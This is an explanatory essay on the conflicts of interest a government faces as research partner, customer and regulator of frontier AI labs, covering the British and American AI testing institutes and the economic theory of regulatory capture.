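# Can Governments Partner Closely with an AI Lab and Still Regulate It?

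## Three roles a government can have towards one AI lab

An AI lab, or frontier developer, is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each set up a small body of specialists to test the labs' models, often before public release, and to study safety with the labs' staff. The British government has also agreed with all three companies to look for uses of their products in public services. Many legislators and voters also expect governments to restrain these companies if a model turns out to be dangerous. Such a government is a lab's research partner, customer and regulator (or would-be regulator), and it needs something different from the lab in each role.

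A government acting as a lab's research partner needs goodwill and access. Outside scientists can learn something about a model from the version on public sale, but they learn much more from an unreleased version, a version without safety filters, and the engineers who built it. The lab can refuse this access unless a law requires it. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe such a partnership from Google DeepMind's side. The company shares proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two publish together. One of their topics is how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering.

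As a customer, a government needs a good product at a good price. To get that, it has to be willing to buy from another supplier, and it has to know about the product's faults before it signs.

A regulator needs to be able to say no to the lab. That takes statutory power to demand access, require a report or stop a release, and officials who are free to use that power even when doing so has serious downsides.

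### A worked example

Suppose a government's research institute has a three-year safety programme with one lab. The lab gives the institute's scientists each new model six weeks before release. The welfare ministry runs its benefits helpline on the lab's current model and has based next year's budget on the next one, which is cheaper to run and makes fewer mistakes. Four weeks before the new model's release, the scientists find that a persistent user can get it to write working attacks on hospital software. They succeeded in seven of twenty attempts. The lab's engineers think a filter will fix the problem, but the scientists doubt it. The law allows the government to delay the release by three months, and the scientists' result is strong enough to justify doing so.

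The roles of partner and regulator can conflict. The scientists got their result only because the lab gave them access. If the government uses the result to delay the model, the lab's managers will see that giving access led to the delay, and they may provide the next model one week before release instead of six, or with its filters already on. If the government protects the programme by not acting on the result, it has information that it cannot use. A joint programme of this kind may also have helped design the model's safeguards, in which case the scientists are judging their own work.

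The conflict between the government's roles as customer and regulator is less open. Officials at the welfare ministry want the new model on time. They can reasonably ask whether the filter would be enough, and whether three months could be cut to six weeks, without asking anyone to bury the result. The government's role as regulator can also affect the purchase. A lab waiting for a decision on its main product has good reason to offer the ministry a discount, and a ministry that knows this could hold out for a bigger one. The government would then be using a safety power to bargain over price, which is unfair to the lab and doesn't help patients.

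The roles of partner and customer would conflict even if the government had no power to regulate the lab. Suppose the helpline contract comes up for renewal in the same month, and the scientists learned of the flaw under a promise of confidentiality. They would have to break that promise to warn the ministry, which would otherwise sign without knowing about a flaw that another part of the same government knows about. Rival suppliers would have a grievance either way, because the lab has had three years to learn what civil servants want.

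If the government does delay the model, this is what it stands to lose:

- As research partner: the six weeks' notice, the versions without filters, the easy conversations with the lab's engineers, and perhaps the joint papers.
- As customer: three months of a cheaper and better helpline, and any discount that depended on good relations. The minister also has to explain why claimants should trust a company whose newest product the government has just blocked.
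- As regulator: rather little at first, since saying no is the job. But it may lose in court if the evidence proves thin, and if the partnership cools it will have less evidence for its next decision.

Regulating the lab might prevent an attack on a hospital, but nobody could identify the attack it prevented. The losses come quickly and fall on particular officials, while the benefit is spread across the whole public and is mostly invisible. This difference can sway even an honest official.

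A government can partly control how heavy the losses are. If a law requires the lab to hand over its models, the lab cannot respond to a delay by withholding the next one, although it can still be slow and unhelpful. If the helpline can run on a competitor's model, the ministry can wait without serious harm.

### The British and American arrangements

Neither country is quite in the position of the example, mainly because neither country's testing body can delay a model.

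The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed on 14 February 2025, according to a note in the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ministers ruled out a regulatory role from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that would test models, do research and voluntarily pass on information. It would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions" or certify any system as safe. Ministers argued that the state should do this work because some national-security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

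Three years on, AISI has more staff but no new powers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said it had over a hundred technical experts and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is still not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that labs will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a lab's safety assessment differs from the public one. The ten gaps they list in British law include the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acted as a partner when he asked the companies to be transparent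 and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The partnership is based on memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written statements of intended cooperation that usually have no legal force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, agreed one with each of the three labs in 2025: the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

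| Lab and date | Public services | Science and the economy | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Exploring how AI could help people find government information and services online | Scientific work with British research and data; support for startups and universities; Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks |
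| OpenAI, July 2025 | Finding uses across government, possibly in justice, defence and security, and education technology | Possible investment in data centres and research infrastructure | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with AISI; possible joint safety research |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of its Gemini model built on England's national curriculum; possible loan of engineers | Priority access for British scientists to its newest scientific models; help with automated laboratories | Priority access for AISI to frontier models; joint research; work on national cyber defence |

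All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding, and none commits a department to buy anything. Much of the OpenAI text lists things the parties "may" do. The Google DeepMind text is the most definite of the three, runs for 36 months, and is the only one with a clause on organisational conflicts of interest. Each document is between one department and one company, and covers both the use of the company's products and the testing of its models. A minister who is pleased with either arrangement therefore has a reason to worry about upsetting the other, though this does not show that either side has ever traded one for the other.

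The American body, which has had three names, began as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set terms for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the labs.

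In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reorganised the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and made the center industry's main point of contact in the government. The center continued testing models, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the older agreements to fit its new instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continue under updated memoranda. By then CAISI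 had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had the kind of access a lab gives to people it trusts; NIST noted that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include voluntary agreements, voluntary standards, evaluations, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The list includes no enforcement powers. So CAISSI is a tester and in part a promoter, but like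 AISI it is not a regulator. As NIST describes them, its agreements with the labs cover testing and research but not purchases.

### Conflict of interest, capture and corruption

A body has a conflict of interest when its other activities or relationships could impair its judgement, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The government in the worked example had one from the day it put the helpline on the lab's model, before any scientist had found anything.

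Regulatory capture is an outcome in which a regulator's decisions steadily bend towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Scholars have several models of how this happens, and in some of them the regulator simply depends on the industry for its facts. Corruption requires an official to trade a decision for a private benefit, as when the head of the institute shelves the hospital result because the lab has promised a job. Suppose that only the lab's engineers really understand the tests, that the institute comes to rely on their reading of each result, and that after five years every model passes. The institute has then been captured, though there may be no single act that a prosecutor could charge.

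Ordinary cooperation can look much like capture from outside. The institute might show the lab the result, give its engineers two weeks to build the filter, test the model again and let the release go ahead because the attacks no longer work. A lenient decision may be right, so one decision rarely settles whether a regulator is captured. A better test is whether, over many decisions, the agency ever rules against the company when the evidence warrants it, and whether it could have found that evidence without the company's help.

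Structural separation, the most drastic remedy for a conflict of interest, puts promotion, partnership or purchasing in one body and regulation in another, with separate leadership and budgets. A firewall is a milder version, a rule that keeps people or information in one role away from another inside a single organisation. The British government used the milder kind of separation when it created AISI. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that safety research and testing went to the new institute, while the search for public-sector uses of AI stayed with DSIT. But the institute was also part of DSIT, so both teams answered to the same secretary of state.

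In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT. It moved AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (*Machinery of Government changes*). Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objected that this scattered expertise, since the Government Digital Service and its AI incubator went to a different department. For conflicts of interest, it matters more that the officials who promote AI in government and the scientists who test it still share a department, now one much closer to the prime minister.

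### Four views

The debate over AISI's future illustrates a broader disagreement about whether people who depend on a lab's trust should also have power over it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers but keeping it out of regulation, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The campaign group ControlAI also wants AISI to be independent, but as a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards.

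There are four views on the wider question. The first is that the partner and the regulator must be separate bodies, because working closely with a lab biases even honest people. The second is that a regulator has to work closely with the labs, because otherwise it will not understand what it is regulating. The third is that the conflicts of interest are real but ordinary, and that it is enough to require disclosure, firewalls, and cooling-off periods before officials may take jobs with the companies. The fourth is that oversight should be outside government, because a state that wants the technology badly enough will pressure any office it controls.

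These views differ on a few questions of fact. One is whether a regulator can learn enough about a frontier model without the lab's goodwill if the law compels the lab to give it access. Another is whether working together distorts decisions even when everyone follows the rules, and who enforces those rules against a minister who wants a deal with the lab. A third is who would pay overseers outside government, and what they could do if a lab ignored them.

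## The view that partner and regulator must be separate bodies

Supporters of structural separation think that an office that depends on a lab's goodwill will eventually decide cases with that goodwill in mind, however honest its staff are. European telecoms law already requires a similar separation when a state both owns an operator and regulates the market. An AI regulator separate from AISI was proposed in the House of Commons in November 2026.

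Economists developed most of the theory behind this view long before AI labs existed, to explain oil quotas, railway commissions and electricity prices. It therefore needs some adapting, and in places it doesn't fit AI labs.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

Before the 1970s, many economists saw regulation as a way to fix market failures such as monopoly. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The paper became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

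One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which kept out cheap foreign oil and cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 per person. Anyone who spent one weekend learning how the quota worked and another writing to Congress would have given up time worth more than the quota cost them. Far fewer oil companies shared the gains, and they could afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. Voters also couldn't reject the quota by itself, because an election combines hundreds of questions into one choice. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes ten well-funded opponents and gets very little gratitude from voters.

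Stigler found the same pattern in the rules for trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and the states were setting truck weight limits. The limits tended to be stricter where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Texas and Louisiana had a rule that is hard to justify on road-safety grounds. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore take the train's business.

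The same arithmetic applies fairly well to AI. Suppose a three-month delay costs a lab $100 million and spares the public, on average, $300 million of damage from attacks on hospitals. In a country of 60 million people, the benefit is $5 each. The delay is well worth it, but the lab will send its best people to argue against it and hardly anyone will argue for it.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into equations and rejected as too simple the conclusion that one group wins outright. Peltzman's regulator wants the largest possible political majority, and loses consumers' support when prices rise and producers' support when profits fall. The profit curve is flat at its peak, the monopoly price, so a small price cut there costs producers almost nothing and pleases some consumers. At the lowest price that keeps firms in business, a small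 increase pleases producers and does consumers little harm. A regulator who wants support from both therefore sets a price in between, where the support gained from one more dollar of profit equals the support lost through the price rise that produces it.

With AI, the strictness of testing takes the place of the price in Peltzman's model. His regulator would test less strictly than the public would want if it were paying attention, but would not approve every model. If the same office also runs a research programme with the lab, it too would lose something by being strict, so it would favour the lab further. The result might be a six-week delay where the evidence justified three months, which is much harder to detect than blanket approval.

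Stigler dismissed critics who scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated. He thought that to get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. Structural separation can change what officials are rewarded for, but it does much less to change who influences the minister, which limits how much anyone should expect from it.

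Some lawyers use the same theory to argue against having an AI regulator at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them, and would rather rely on courts applying general law on harm, fraud and contract. Courts are harder to lobby, but they mostly act after the damage is done. A government with no AI regulator would also still buy from the labs and do research with them, while employing nobody whose job was to refuse them.

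### What it takes to make an agency report bad news

Stigler and Peltzman explain why a politician might favour an industry, but they say less about the officials who examine the product and know things the politicians don't. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper; journal article 1991) models that situation with a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm.

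1. The firm's technology is either cheap or expensive to run, and only the firm knows which. The legislature pays the firm's costs. If it can't tell the two types apart, a cheap firm can pose as an expensive one, make less effort and keep the difference.
2. The legislature employs an agency to investigate. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has and claim that the search failed.
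3. The firm learns what the agency has found. If the proof would cost the firm money, the firm has a reason to pay for silence. Laffont and Tirole count as payment not only bribes but also future jobs, friendly personal relations, and holding back from public criticism of the agency.
4. Such payments are inefficient. Bribery carries legal risk, and officials with a sense of public duty would rather have honest income. To give officials something they value at one dollar, the firm has to spend one dollar plus an extra cost, λ.

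The most that the firm can usefully offer is therefore its stake divided by 1 + λ. To prevent a deal, the legislature has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the agency. If R is the agency's reward for reporting and S is the firm's stake in silence, the condition is

R ≥ S ÷ (1 + λ)

A lab would want officials to stay silent about a dangerous flaw rather than low costs, but the same reasoning applies. If λ is 3, the lab spends $4 for every $1 of value that reaches the officials. To avoid the delay that costs it $100 million, it could offer them up to $25 million in value, so the reward for reporting the flaw must be worth at least that much to them. If tougher rules on gifts and jobs raise λ to 9, a reward of $10 million is enough.

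In practice, an agency's reward for an unwelcome finding is a bigger budget, promotion, professional reputation, or public credit for preventing a disaster, rather than a bonus. Public credit is a weak reward because nobody can point to a disaster that didn't happen. Rewarding lenient officials may also cost a firm less than it seems. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer offering the prospect of a good job to making a hidden payment, because its hiring is public and every serving official can see that it rewards lenient ones.

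Laffont and Tirole's firm can offer the agency something extra, but the agency doesn't already depend on the firm. A research partner does. It has early access to models, joint papers and helpful engineers, and it may lose them if it reports the flaw. Call the value of that loss L. Silence now brings the agency whatever the lab offers and also spares it the loss, so the condition becomes

R ≥ S ÷ (1 + λ) + L

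If L is $5 million, the required reward rises from $25 million to $30 million, three times the yearly budget of CAISSI, the American testing body formerly called CAISI.

| Situation | Lab's stake (S) | λ | Agency's own loss (L) | Reward needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No partnership | $100m | 3 | none | $25m |
| No partnership, strict rules on favours | $100m | 9 | none | $10m |
| Partnership | $100m | 3 | $5m | $30m |
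| Partnership, strict rules on favours | $100m | 9 | $5m | $15m |
| Partnership, smaller stake | $40m | 3 | $5m | $15m |

The figures are invented, but whatever their values, rules against gifts and job offers work by raising λ, which has no effect on L. Even if the law made hidden favours impossible, the agency would still need a $5 million reward to make up for damaging the partnership. The lab doesn't have to threaten anyone or intend any harm, because protecting the partnership looks prudent even to an honest official.

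The best argument for structural separation is that a separate body with the power to refuse does not have to weigh the loss of early access when deciding whether to use that power. This works only if the regulator can find the evidence itself. If the research institute is still the only body that finds flaws, it still has to decide whether to pass them on, and it will lose early access if the regulator acts on its report. A separate regulator therefore needs staff who can test models and the statutory power to demand those models from labs.

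A separate regulator may also find fewer flaws. Suppose a joint body finds 60 of every 100 serious flaws because the lab cooperates, but acts on only half of them, so it stops 30. A separate regulator that finds 40 and acts on 36 stops more, but one that finds 25 stops fewer even if it acts on all of them. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's investigation budget determines its chance of finding proof, so their model can't show which case is more realistic.

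Their other remedy is to shrink the firm's stake. The legislature in the model does this by covering more of the firm's costs as they arise, so that a low-cost firm gains less by posing as a high-cost one. The firm then has less reason to cut its costs. A government could shrink a lab's stake by releasing a model in stages, so that a bad result delays one capability for a few weeks instead of the whole product for months. If the stake falls to $40 million, the required reward falls to $15 million, partnership included. But a lab with less to lose from a bad result also has less reason to look for the flaw before the government does.

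One of the model's results does not carry over to AI. In the model, a legislature that is willing to shut down an expensive firm removes the problem, because a cheap firm then gains nothing by posing as one. But a lab has a reason to hide a dangerous flaw because the regulator can stop the release. A stronger regulator therefore faces more pressure and needs more protection from it.

Laffont and Tirole also found that pressures from different groups can add up instead of cancelling out. In one version of the model, environmentalists who want lower output and a firm that wants higher profits both gain when the legislature stays ignorant. The welfare ministry that needs the new model for its helpline could play a similar part, because it wants the release to go ahead and can legally help the testers, for instance by supporting their budget bid. Laffont and Tirole assume for simplicity that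 the legislature itself wants only the public good, and admit that this is unrealistic. The assumption is especially doubtful where one department both tests AI and promotes its use in government, as the British Cabinet Office has done since the reorganisation of July 2026.

### Capture without payment

In the model, no one is ever mistaken, so the agency knows what it has found and chooses whether to hide it. In practice, an agency may come to interpret the evidence as the industry does, and then it would not think it had anything to hide.

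In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one way this can happen, which she called information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as well-resourced companies gaining an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Other writers use the term more broadly for any dependence on the industry for facts. A testing institute that sees a model only through the access a lab provides, and asks the lab's engineers to explain odd results, is dependent in this broader sense even if every answer is truthful, because the lab still chooses what to explain and when.

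The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence through social ties. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses his three forms of it. Officials may be more willing to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people they know, or people they look up to. All three are easy to imagine in AI safety, where government and lab scientists may have studied together, write papers together and admire the same researchers. A firewall that stops officials from sharing documents can do little about this kind of influence.

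Making the regulator a separate body removes only some of the lab's influence on it. Staff who don't write papers with the lab will have fewer friends there and can consult other experts. But if the regulator hires from the same small field, its staff will bring their friendships and assumptions with them.

### Early research on AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei and colleagues, was one of the first attempts to study capture in AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American policy on general-purpose AI, and asked which outcomes would count as capture and how companies were pursuing them. The interviewees worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some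 problems and away from others or set the default standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven named cultural capture through status, according to the abstract.

These counts measure how many interviewees mentioned a channel of influence, not how often the channel changed a decision, and none of the interviewees came from the companies. Still, the frequent mentions of agenda-setting and information matter here because a research partnership gives a lab regular opportunities for both. Wei and colleagues list an agency that achieves only one of its two mandates as one possible sign of capture. However, their remedies begin with technical skill inside government, rights of access, and funding that doesn't come from industry, rather than with separating the two roles.

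Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, then went through 100 news articles by hand and marked 249 instances. The most common groups were attempts to shape the public argument, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how far capture occurs. News reports also rarely cover less visible capture, such as a tester giving a lab the benefit of the doubt.

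Tran and colleagues looked for information capture more directly and mostly didn't find it. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal notices about AI and extracted the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. So companies were not overwhelming officials with technical references, at least in these comments. But outsiders compete with industry on the most equal terms in public comments, because a university can read and answer what a company has published. It can't do that with a private briefing about a model it has never seen. The finding is good evidence against one version of Wagner's worry, but it doesn't show much about a testing partnership.

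### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States tried structural separation in nuclear power. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging them and licensing their reactors for safety. The commission also ran the research laboratories and built nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s its critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. At hearings on emergency cooling systems, experts from the commission's own laboratories publicly questioned the assumptions behind its reactor licensing. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

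The AEC is the classic example of a regulator compromised by its other work, but it was not a simple case of capture by industry. Companies were hesitant at first, and the government had to coax them into nuclear power with research money and a cap on their liability for accidents. The pressure for leniency came in large part from the state's own ambitions. Wei and colleagues count a bad policy as capture only if industry influence produced it, so some of the AEC's failings don't meet their definition, even though they came from a conflict of interest.

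Governments now have similar ambitions for AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a widespread belief among policymakers that their country must give up safety oversight to win a technological race, and argues that doing so makes every country less safe. If the belief is as common as Abiri says, the AI promoter a regulator most needs protection from may be its own government. Making the regulator a separate body does little to protect it if the prime minister appoints its head and wants it to put the race ahead of safety.

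The NRC soon faced the same complaint as the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the NRC's practices still reflected the AEC's promotional outlook, and in 1987 a House subcommittee accused the NRC of being too cosy with the industry. This is consistent with Stigler's theory. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory staff, it dealt with the same companies, and many of its supporters in Congress still wanted reactors. In the model, the split reduced L but did not change the companies' stake.

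Supporters of nuclear power make the reverse complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety has reason to be too strict because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Both complaints may be right about different decisions. At a minimum, the split ensured that after 1974 nobody who licensed a reactor also had the job of persuading companies to build one.

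### How much proof the argument needs

People allege regulatory capture far more often than they demonstrate it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, makes this its main objection to the earlier literature and sets a three-part standard of proof. An accuser should first state what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and finally show that the industry wanted the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A company liking a rule is not enough to prove capture, since the rule may also be a good one.

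Much of the classic work falls short of this. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one available, but saw significant weaknesses in it and in the research meant to support it. Stigler's statistics on occupational licensing were weak, as he admitted, with more than half of his estimated effects not statistically significant. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article put overclaiming first among the article's faults.

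The studies of AI policy don't meet the standard either, and it would be hard to study AISI in a way that did. AISI can't block a release, so it gives no approvals that a researcher could check for leniency. The researcher would instead have to compare what AISI's scientists found with what they told the lab, what they published and what ministers then did. The government and the labs hold most of those records.

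Supporters of separation can fairly answer that it is a precaution. A court reassigns a case if the judge owns shares in the defendant's company, without waiting for evidence of an unfair ruling. But courts already have other judges, whereas a separate AI regulator would have to recruit from the same field as AISI or manage with people who understand the models less well. AISI took about three years to assemble just over a hundred technical experts.

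## The view that a regulator has to work closely with the labs

Supporters of working closely with the labs start from this shortage of people who understand the models. They think that officials who keep their distance will write rules for outdated technology and miss faults that the labs' engineers could have pointed out. Most of them accept that close contact can lead to capture, but they fear ignorance more. In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) objects to the word "capture" because it implies that a close relationship is bad before anyone has looked at the results. Reiss would rather study when such relationships help the public and when they harm it.

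### The argument from expertise

For AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge needed to write and enforce good rules sits inside a few companies.
2. That knowledge changes within months.
3. Governments cannot buy it in.
4. Companies share it fully only with officials they work with and trust.
5. A regulator therefore has to work closely with the companies.

The labs do have most of the knowledge a regulator needs. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices. Even early proposals for regulation drew on lab staff. The 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But the same paper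 warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A lab can't tell a regulator about a capability it hasn't found, and a government tester using different methods may find it first.

The speed of change in AI affects testing more than the rest of a regulator's work. A test designed for one model may be useless on its successor a few months later. But checking whether a lab reported an incident or followed its own safety policy requires auditors and lawyers, whose skills go out of date slowly.

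Governments can hire people who have some of this knowledge. AISI has recruited a large technical staff, while its American counterpart has a far smaller budget, so part of the shortage comes from how much governments choose to spend. Keeping that knowledge current is harder, because an engineer who left a lab two years ago has no first-hand experience of how it trains models now.

Most of the argument therefore depends on trust. A law can force a lab to hand over a model and its documents, but a resentful lab can answer only the questions it is asked. If officials can get the important facts without friendly relations, the case for working closely with labs is weak.

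### Voluntary reports in aviation

Reiss's best evidence comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States. Since 1975 it has waived penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems, with exceptions such as criminal behaviour. It made agreements with 73 carriers between 1990 and 2009. In 2001 it also promised by regulation not to use the reports for punishment or release them under freedom-of-information law. The programmes produced about 900,000 reports, and research by Russell Mills linked them to safety orders the FAA later issued. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss doesn't credit the reports with this, because many other things changed too.

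The FAA also provides one of the best counterexamples. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes were flying in breach of a safety order, some of them with fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm in 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers and nothing happened. FAA staff also warned the airline of upcoming inspections.

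The results may have differed because the reporting programmes had written terms and covered dozens of carriers, while the Southwest relationship depended on a few people with discretion over one company. A testing partnership with an AI lab shares features with both, since it has a written agreement but a handful of scientists deal with the same few companies year after year.

### Responsive regulation

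The best-known theory of how a regulator can work closely with companies and still be firm with them comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They advise a regulator to begin with persuasion and to get tougher only with companies that don't cooperate. Braithwaite had concluded from interviews in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes that managers have mixed motives. Many comply because they think it is right, and punishing them at the first opportunity insults them and loses their goodwill. Others will exploit a regulator who only persuades.

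One version of their "enforcement pyramid" escalates from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. Most cases should end at the bottom. The middle steps matter because an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know this. They also think a regulator with severe sanctions in reserve can settle more cases by talking. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group, including the Reserve Bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but it could not show whether those agencies got better results.

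AISI has only the tools at the bottom of this pyramid. Responsive regulation doesn't support keeping it as a friendly tester without powers, since the theory holds that persuasion works largely because penalties back it up.

There is also some evidence that penalties matter less than the theory implies. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing-home sector and compared their answers with compliance records. Executives' belief that inspectors would catch them partly predicted compliance, but the likelihood and severity of punishment did not. The range of penalties was narrow, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of a very large one. It suggests that a regulator should worry at least as much about finding faults as about the size of its fines. This supports working closely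 with the labs if close contact helps the regulator find more faults.

### Why cooperation can pay

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) explained how a company and a regulator could cooperate without goodwill. His model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his example of a factory that emits sulphur. The factory can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can enforce the rules flexibly or to the letter.

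| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

Good faith and flexibility work well together because the firm can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, even if it breaks the letter of a rule. But the firm always saves $1 million by evading, and the agency always gets 25 more tons of cuts by being strict. If they meet only once, the firm evades and the agency is strict, so pollution falls by 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when it could have fallen by 100 tons for $2 million.

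When the firm and the agency meet repeatedly, complying costs the firm less than evading if the agency plays "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying the firm's previous move. Over ten rounds, a firm that always complies pays $20 million. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in each of the other nine, or $28 million in all. The agency removes 1,000 tons if the firm always complies and 725 if it always evades. Cooperation lasts as long as neither side knows which round will be the last and both value the next round enough, which with the numbers in the table means at least half as much as the present one.

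Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, because there are few labs, they release models often, and the same testers can deal with them each time. The stakes are less favourable to cooperation. Suppose that evading the rules on one important release would gain a lab nine times what it would lose in each later round after cooperation broke down. The lab would then comply only if it valued the next round at least 90 per cent as much as the present one. A company that thinks it is in a winner-takes-all race may not be that patient. Tit for tat also requires the agency to notice evasion, and a tester may not know that a lab held back a worrying result.

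### Why the same conditions invite capture

In the Australian survey, agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies if they regulated few of them, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also encourage capture and corruption. The standard remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and give one agency several industries to regulate, but Ayres and Braithwaite had already observed in their article *Tripartism* (1991) that these measures make cooperation harder.

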